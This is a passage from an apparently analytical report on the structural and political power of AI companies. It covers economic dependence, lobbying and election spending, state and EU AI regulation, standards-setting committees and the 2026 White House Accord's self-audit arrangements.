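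AI investment also displaces other activity. Home building fell at a rate of 3.3%, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributed this to data centres crowding it out. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, found that construction of other business buildings had been falling since early 2025, amid reports that companies could not find workers. If companies stopped building data centres, some of the workers building them would eventually build something else.

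Officials may still act on the larger number. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth, warned that a reversal would risk a recession, and wrote that "we can't afford to go backwards". Structural power works through officials' expectations, so a misleading statistic can increase it.

### Taxes, jobs and local budgets

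Nvidia's net profit in the October quarter was $12.2 billion lower than its operating income, and most of the difference is probably tax. Over a year, a difference of that size would come to $49 billion, about a tenth of the corporate income tax the federal government collected in fiscal 2025 but under 1% of its total revenue. Some of the tax goes to states and foreign governments.

The US government has a direct financial interest in Nvidia's sales to China. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* that the administration approved chip exports in 2025 in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and later let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip for a 25% cut. This revenue gives the government a reason to approve exports that its own security officials might want to stop.

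Data centres can bring in a lot of local tax but create few permanent jobs. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that a typical data centre employs about 50 people once it is running, compared with up to 1,500 during construction. In five counties and cities where the industry was well established, data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue.

The economist Raymond Vernon called the usual course of such deals an "obsolescing bargain". A company has more bargaining power before it builds, when it can still go elsewhere, and loses that advantage once it has invested. AI data centres fit this only partly, because their chips need replacing every few years and the owner can install the next generation in another county. In Loudoun County, which has the largest concentration of data centres in Virginia, the supervisors nonetheless voted in March 2025 to end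 automatic approval for new ones, after residents complained about noise and power lines. Culpepper would predict this for an issue that voters can see and hear.

### Savings and the stock market

Market value matters more for household savings than for any other kind of dependence. Mills (2026), in *How Nvidia's scandal knocked thousands off your 401(k)*, reports that Nvidia makes up about 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that about 40% of the index is tied to the AI boom. The loss to a saver is

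loss = savings × share of the fund in the company × fall in its price

A $100,000 investment in an index fund with 8% of its money in Nvidia would lose $2,400 if Nvidia's shares fell by 30%. It would lose $12,000 if everything in the fund tied to AI fell by 30%. The average American baby boomer has about $260,000 in a workplace retirement account, and would lose about $31,000 in that broader fall if all of it were in such a fund.

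Falling share prices also reduce spending and tax revenue. Economists often estimate that people spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose, so a $10 trillion loss to American households would cut annual spending by about $300 billion, or 1% of GDP. Baker thinks stock gains are already driving the growth in consumption. California is especially exposed because its highest-earning 1% pay 40% to 50% of its income tax, and much of their income comes from shares.

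The richest 10% of American households own almost 90% of the shares held by households, so most voters would lose little directly if share prices fell. But they would notice a recession, and older people, who hold most retirement savings, vote more than young people.

By Trump's account, Nvidia's falling share price helped bring about Huang's reinstatement. According to Osmonbekov, Trump said he had also assured the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. The episode shows that the influence of a company's share price can extend to government oversight of the company. *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang* (Casiano and Sorace, 2026) reports his later justification for intervening.

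The promise is strong evidence that a falling share price can weaken a government's willingness to enforce the law. But Trump was already an ally of Huang's, and the president's investment accounts had bought at least $152,004 of Nvidia stock in September, so concern for voters' savings was not the only possible motive. The promise didn't bind Congress, and at a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia's chips had been improperly diverted (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted*, 2026).

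The help may have reduced Nvidia's independence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the episode set a precedent for government meddling inside companies (quoted in Peck, *It's still Trump's stock market*, 2026). Trump has since raised the idea of a government stake in Nvidia (Political Wire, *Trump Serious About Nvidia Stake*, 2026). At early December prices, 1% of the company would cost $33 billion, more than the $30.8 billion total of the 49 corporate investments the administration has announced since January 2025. A stake would give the government more influence over Nvidia but also increase its losses when the shares fall.

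### Ireland

Few rich countries depend on a handful of companies as much as Ireland does. Excluding back taxes from Apple, corporation tax raised about €28 billion in 2024, more than a quarter of all tax revenue. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's independent budget watchdog, estimated that three companies paid 46% of this, which is about an eighth of all Irish tax. The council did not name them, but commentators generally assume they are Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly.

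Ireland also leads privacy investigations of many of these companies for the whole European Union, because EU law gives that role to the authority in the country where a company has its European base. Its Data Protection Commission handles Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Other national authorities can object to its draft decisions, as they have when they wanted tougher ones, and a board of all the authorities decides if they can't agree.

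| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, January 2023 | €46 million to €59 million | €390 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the US, May 2023 | none | €1.2 billion |

Other evidence also suggests that Ireland's enforcement is soft. Ireland appealed alongside Apple against a 2016 European Commission order to collect €13 billion in back taxes from the company, and lost in 2024. The government was probably thinking about future investment. In 2025 it appointed a former Meta lobbyist, Niamh Sweeney, as one of its three data protection commissioners.

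However, the commission had imposed roughly €4 billion in fines by the end of 2025, far more than any other national authority in the EU. Its budget rose from under €2 million in 2014 to about €28 million in 2024. In 2024 it took the social network X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok AI model, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. The commission defended its low draft fines by saying it read the law differently.

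Most of the large fines fell on Meta and TikTok, which are not thought to be among the three largest taxpayers. By the end of 2025 the commission had not fined Apple at all. This pattern fits the theory that tax dependence protects a company, but Apple also relies much less on advertising built from personal data. The evidence suggests that dependence made Irish enforcement slower and milder at first, and that pressure from other countries offset much of that effect.

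### Finland and Denmark

Nokia, the phone maker, produced about 4% of Finland's GDP and a fifth of its exports in 2000. By that measure it was several times as important to Finland as Nvidia is to the United States. In 2009 the Finnish parliament passed a law that critics called "Lex Nokia". It let employers who suspected leaks of trade secrets inspect records of their staff's emails, such as recipients and attachment sizes, but not their contents.

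The newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported that Nokia had threatened to leave Finland if parliament rejected the law. Nokia and the prime minister, Matti Vanhanen, denied it. If the report was right, Nokia made an ordinary threat that its size made credible. Otherwise, legislators may still have anticipated what Nokia wanted, or agreed that companies needed protection from spies. The case shows that a country's dependence on a company can make such a law easier to pass, but not that it did so in Finland. Nokia's power was short-lived, since its phone business collapsed and in 2013 it agreed to sell that business to Microsoft.

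Denmark is a better test of market value as a measure of economic dependence. The market value of Novo Nordisk, the drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy, passed Denmark's GDP in 2023. It was over $600 billion in mid-2024 and had fallen by about two thirds by the end of 2025.

Denmark's real economy was exposed too. Without the pharmaceutical industry, Danish GDP would hardly have grown in 2023. In August 2025 the government cut its growth forecast for the year from 3% to 1.4%, partly because of Novo Nordisk. The next month the company announced 9,000 job cuts, including about 5,000 in Denmark, which is less than 0.2% of Danish jobs.

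Danish politics changed much less than Novo Nordisk's share price. In late 2024, when the company was still worth more than Denmark's GDP, the Danish Medicines Agency restricted subsidies for Ozempic to patients who had first tried cheaper drugs. The fall in the share price led to no obvious reversal of rules the company had won at its peak. Officials mainly responded by publishing growth figures with and without the pharmaceutical industry. Novo Nordisk is controlled by a foundation and sells mostly abroad, so Danish voters had less to lose from a fall in its shares than Americans have from a fall in Nvidia's.

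### Too costly to let fail

Debt could spread the failure of one AI company to many others. *Jensen Huang Faces Congress. Can Washington Afford to Take Him On?* (Averre, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would have to cover some of the developers' losses and would lose one of its largest sources of demand. Including similar deals, Nvidia's total exposure is up to $118 billion.

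The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has tried to measure the wider web:

- Companies issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.
- AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets, such as future leases, exceed $3 trillion, Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).
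- The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers and others involved in the boom, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

In the Fed's latest survey, 87% of financial contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

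Averre compares Nvidia with AIG, the insurer that guaranteed other institutions' mortgage investments before 2008 and received up to $182.3 billion in federal help. One weakness of the comparison is that AIG could not pay what it owed, while Nvidia's entire $118 billion exposure is less than two quarters of its current profit. But Nvidia would have to pay when its customers were failing, and its profit would then be much lower.

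A government could accept the failure of one developer, such as OpenAI, more easily than a fall in the whole industry, in which banks, suppliers and retirement funds would all lose money at once. OpenAI's models have competitors, and a bankrupt company can keep operating. When the American telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, its shareholders lost almost everything, but its network kept running. A government might likewise need to keep data centres working without rescuing their investors.

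Officials have given mixed signals about rescuing AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure, then said the company was not seeking one. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. A year later the White House intervened to save one chief executive's job. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the White House communications director, Steven Cheung: "We have to protect our geniuses." Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), said that technology oligarchs should pay for any rescue.

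The expectation that a government will rescue a company can weaken oversight long before the company needs help. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could harm the economy. An actual rescue can strengthen oversight. When the US government rescued AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company and replaced its chief executive.

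## Lobbying and election spending

Structural power leaves few records because it works without companies having to ask for anything. Lobbying and election spending leave more, because American and European rules require companies to report some of what they spend, on fixed dates and in a fixed form. Outsiders can therefore observe this indicator more easily than dependence.

### What companies must disclose

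| Channel | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying the US federal government | A quarterly total, the topics, the lobbyists' names and the agencies they contacted | Which officials they met, what they asked for, spending per topic |
| Lobbying the EU | A yearly cost estimate, often a range, in the EU's Transparency Register | Most lobbying of national governments |
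| Super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates | Donors and payments | The people behind a donor that is a nonprofit or a shell company |
| Trade associations | The association's own lobbying total | How much of it each member paid for |
| Think tanks | Whatever they choose to publish about donors | Often the amounts and conditions |
| Former officials on the payroll | Their registration, if they lobby | Advice they give inside the company |

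In the United States, people have to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they spend working for a client, so a chief executive can visit the White House every month without registering.

Reported lobbying totals can differ between sources. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports counts that money twice. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put Google's spending at $3.57 million, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put that of its parent company, Alphabet, at $5.3 million. Double counting or the inclusion of Alphabet's other companies may explain the gap.

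Think tank funding is harder to trace. In 2017 the American think tank New America dismissed a team of researchers after the team's leader praised an EU fine on Google. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million. New America denied that Google had asked for the dismissal, and disclosure forms would not have shown whether it had.

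The evidence on former officials is better. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator earned 24% less when that senator left office. Clients were apparently paying for the connection as well as for expertise. Companies can also hire former officials for jobs other than lobbying. Fortune reported in November that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary.

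### Six companies' lobbying budgets

The table covers only federal lobbying. Most of the 2025 totals come from Bloomberg's count, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The OpenAI figure is from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and the Anthropic figures are from Quartz (2026). Nvidia's 2026 figure is from Issue One, and the remaining 2026 figures are from Axios. The third column shows each company's 2025 total divided by its revenue for that year.

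| Company | 2025 | Per $1 million of revenue | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $131 | $5.99 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | $33 | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $31 | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $23 | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | about $3.1 million | over $600 | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million | about $230 | $1.2 million |

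Anthropic spent less than 0.1% of its 2025 revenue on lobbying, though its ratio is the least certain because it relies on press estimates of about $5 billion in revenue. Nvidia's 2025 lobbying budget equals about eight minutes of its operating income at the October quarter's rate. Together the six companies spent roughly $60 million, about 1% of the $5.33 billion that LegiList counts for all federal lobbying that year.

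The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up by a third in two years. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, and Microsoft spent €7 million.

These rankings do not match any sensible ranking of power. Meta spent more than five times as much on lobbying as Nvidia in 2025, yet Nvidia persuaded the White House to let it sell advanced chips to China again. Jensen Huang's personal access to the president probably mattered more than the company's lobbying budget. Ranking by spending per dollar of revenue gives even odder results, putting the smallest companies on top, because even a company with little revenue needs a Washington office of some minimum size.

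The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why companies spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. One possible answer is that political spending buys little influence. Another is that a company gets most of its influence in other ways, such as through the jobs it provides or the information officials need from it, and its lobbyists only have to point this out.

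### Does spending predict policy?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues that a sample of Washington lobbyists said they were working on between 1999 and 2002. For each issue, the study identified everyone active on each side, measured their money, staff and allies, and checked what had happened after up to four years. Policy had not changed at all on about 60% of the issues, and the link between a side's resources and its success was weak.

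Money can affect lobbying outcomes through existing policy, which already reflects earlier fights that wealthy groups tended to win. A new campaign therefore starts from a position that suits them, and defending that position is much easier than changing it. Few binding federal rules apply to AI companies, so a stalemate in Congress is a victory for a company that opposes regulation and a defeat for one that wants Congress to override state laws.

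A 2016 study of energy policy by the economist Karam Kang found that lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on the chance that a policy was enacted. Even so, the average return on the money spent was over 130%. The study covered all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy sector's lobbying on it. Kang estimated a model in which each company decides how much to spend based on what it stands to gain and what its opponents spend.

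Small lobbying budgets can be very profitable and still be almost no help in predicting who will win a particular fight. In a hypothetical case, a provision is worth $1 billion to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.23 percentage points. The company gains $2.3 million on average, a return of 130%, but nobody watching Congress would notice such a small change in the odds.

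John de Figueiredo and Brian Richter reviewed research on lobbying in 2014. Researchers agreed on some basic facts, including that companies and trade associations account for most lobbying spending and that large companies are more likely to lobby. Cause and effect were much harder to establish, because companies choose when to lobby and spend most when they have most to lose.

Suppose that without lobbying, mild bills would pass 20% of the time and harsh bills 60%. Companies spend $1 million against each mild bill and $10 million against each harsh one, and every million cuts the chance of passage by two percentage points.

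| Bill | Chance without lobbying | Spending against it | Chance with lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | $1 million | 18% |
| Harsh | 60% | $10 million | 40% |

An observer sees only the last two columns. Bills that companies spent heavily against passed more than twice as often as the others, so lobbying seems to the observer to backfire, although it stopped a third of the harsh bills that would otherwise have passed.

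Researchers get around this by looking for differences that the lobbying organisation did not choose. In 2006 de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman studied American universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are grants that Congress writes into spending bills. Universities with a home-state senator on the committee that controls spending received $11 to $17 in earmarks for each dollar they spent on lobbying. Those with no senator or representative on the spending committees got no measurable return.

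AI companies also spend more on lobbying when they are under threat. Anthropic spent a record amount in the second quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June that took its models offline. OpenAI also spent a record amount while the government was delaying its latest model. In the third quarter, as Congress and the public turned more critical, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 22% more than in the second, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). An index that counted these increases as growing power would have risen when the companies were in trouble.

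### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo yearly independent audits and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it.

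Newsom vetoed the bill in September, arguing that a rule based on model size would miss smaller models used in dangerous ways. It is hard to say how much the opponents contributed to the veto, since several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also spoken against the bill.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, trade associations opposed it, and OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead. The companies weakened the regulation and delayed it by a year, but did not prevent it.

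The same process happened within a single bill, New York's RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Investors and industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or rewrite it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text based on California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation, about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and $3 million after that.

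The companies did not get everything they wanted. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and set up a new office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version.

In spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic openly disagreed over an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports. OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315. According to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped the same requirement less than a year before the signing.

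Anyone scoring these bills would have to decide which companies' victories to count. The defeat of SB 1047 can be counted as a win for the industry, but Anthropic had ended up mildly in favour of the bill. Anthropic can also benefit from a law that OpenAI opposes, because it markets itself partly on safety and may gain if its rivals have to meet standards it already follows.

### Attempts to override state laws

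Most large AI companies prefer one set of federal rules to fifty sets of state rules. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for a ten-year ban on state regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban.

The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn by attaching a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and failed again. NOTUS attributes both defeats to opposition from both parties.

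In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The order gave the companies help that Congress had refused them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

Congress has since moved further from what the companies asked for. By early December 2026, members had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. None has become law, and Baumgartner's findings suggest that most of them won't, regardless of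 who lobbies.

### The November 2026 midterms

The companies' allies also tried to influence who would vote on such bills. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future's rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that the money not go to elections.

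AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, much less than the industry gave. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not name their donors. Some of the difference is unspent, and some probably went to state races or to work that no one has to report. The public can't always trace the money super PACs do spend, either. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

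By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. Such records mean little because super PACs can pick candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) tested this on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

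The AI networks mostly avoided competitive general elections. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to those races. A primary in a safe seat can matter more than the general election, since it decides who will hold the seat for years. In Texas, Leading the Future spent $500,000 to support Jessica Steinmann, who won a Republican primary in a safe district. But President Trump had also endorsed her, so she may not have needed the money.

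The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may not have changed how the district's representative will vote on AI. The side that spent almost twice as much lost, which shows that spending totals are a poor predictor of results.

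In the general election, the industry's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. That night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This fits well with Culpepper's rule that business loses power as the public pays attention, and the industry's own advertising may have drawn some of that attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

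Super PACs could still influence politicians they never spend against. White argues that much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes from fear of what they might spend. If the attack on Bores was meant as a warning, it had little visible effect. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 a month after Bores lost, and the three federal proposals followed.

Direct donations to candidates look more like payment for access than attempts to change election results. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks this money, lists $108,887 from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both held safe seats. Donors who give almost the same amount to both leaders will have supported the one in charge, whichever party wins.

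AI itself could give companies a new means of persuasion, since experiments have shown that conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions. There is little evidence so far that companies have used it this way. Barnett cites a single documented case, in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site aimed at discrediting critics.

### The delay of the EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on these duties and on the separate ones for general-purpose models.

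They got most of the first request. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took effect in August 2025 as planned. All three signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, and Meta refused.

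The delay had causes besides lobbying. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, several governments had not appointed their regulators, and the Trump administration was pressing Europe to relax its technology rules. European manufacturers and employers also gained more from the delay than the American developers did, so it is weak evidence of the developers' power.

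Still, this was the companies' clearest success since the veto of SB 1047, and it came on an issue few voters followed. Corporate Europe Observatory puts the whole digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, which is less than AI companies and their backers gave to American political groups before the midterms.

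## Influence over technical standards and control of safety evidence

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards behind them were late. Under the AI Act, a committee of outside experts decides much of what those duties mean in practice, and many of these experts work for companies that will have to comply. A company can therefore weaken or delay a rule after legislators have passed it, and little of that work appears in lobbying figures. A developer can also affect how authorities apply the rule, because it supplies most of what they know about its AI models.

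### How a committee's text becomes binding

Under the Act, a company that sells software for sorting job applicants must reduce its risks to an "acceptable" level and use representative data. The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable or how representative the data must be. That detail arrives in stages:

1. The European Commission asks a standards organisation to write the technical text. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private non-profit bodies that bring together national standards organisations. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.
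2. Experts in the committee's five working groups write drafts.
3. A public enquiry lets others comment, and the national organisations vote.
4. The Commission checks the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a company following this "harmonised standard" meets the matching requirements of the Act.

Companies may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra cost and uncertainty. A regulator can still order a company to deal with a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but the regulator must first evaluate the system and establish the danger itself. Providers of most high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to check these systems before they go on sale.

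A company can also easily meet a standard without achieving the law's aim. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that standards tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. In the hiring example, an outcome standard might limit the difference in rejection rates between equally qualified men and women. A process standard might require the company to look for bias, record what it finds and take steps to reduce it. A company could do all of this and still sell software that rejects women at twice the rate of equally qualified men.

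The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and its draft on quality management reached public enquiry that October. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) reported that a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments was presented at a plenary meeting in Copenhagen. The committee's delays give companies more time before the duties apply, but there is no good evidence that companies caused them on purpose, and many want the legal certainty of a finished standard. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the committee fails to deliver, so the committee can't block the Act forever.

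### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The group's main finding, that corporate interests hold 55% of the seats, depends on counting every consultant as a corporate representative. Consultants do not have to declare who pays them, so the data support a range of 38% to 55%. The sample may also overrepresent people who sell their expertise, since they have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work.

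More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. IBM's presence probably reflects its long experience of standards work more than its position in AI. Google had fewer representatives than IBM, although it owns more AI compute than anyone else.

A company can increase its influence by joining the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who supported the same view and all reported to the same manager. Working groups decide by consensus, so this can look like broad agreement. The companies also have a head start in drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, said that drafting often begins with an empty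 page and a call for contributions, and that those who already have an internal policy can shape how the standard is framed.

Companies can also influence European standards through international ones. According to iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, JTC 21's remit includes considering whether to adopt standards from the global bodies ISO and IEC. A company that has helped to write an international standard may get the same wording into European law without arguing for it again in Brussels.

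The European Commission told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's majority was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society was better represented than in other areas of product safety. On secrecy, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the transparency principle in the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. The same code commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". After the group complained, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter to the Commission's president, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission replied that it had already been in contact with the group about the same concerns.

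### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a more open procedure for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs, most of them academics, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the resulting code of practice names its chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The AI Office published three drafts before the final text of July 2025.

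Public drafts let outsiders see what changed. The third draft, for example, moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to an optional list. The drafts alone don't show who caused the change, but critics could object to it before the text was final.

Companies still had better access than other participants, because the chairs held separate workshops with model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argued that large technology companies had used their position to weaken the rules. However, the final chapter kept a requirement that developers of the most capable models bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for a model no riskier than one already assessed.

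The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard exists, and they don't have to sign it. xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

In the United States, the federal government has asked companies to write much of the text themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms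 as "police yourselves". Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners of AI compute, did not sign.

The accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has now agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

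By 31 January 2027, each should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

This leaves the companies to write the standards. An auditor who checks a company against its own standard can find that the company broke its rules, but cannot easily find that the rules were too weak. California's SB 53 similarly leaves developers to decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks.

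Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or might accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Another auditor, in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), argued that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

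There is strong evidence from another industry that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired by the factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their factories then polluted less. The accord includes none of these safeguards.

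The government can put some pressure on AI companies. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House task force had told developers to report incidents. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken public promise as deception. Both depend on officials finding out that something went wrong.

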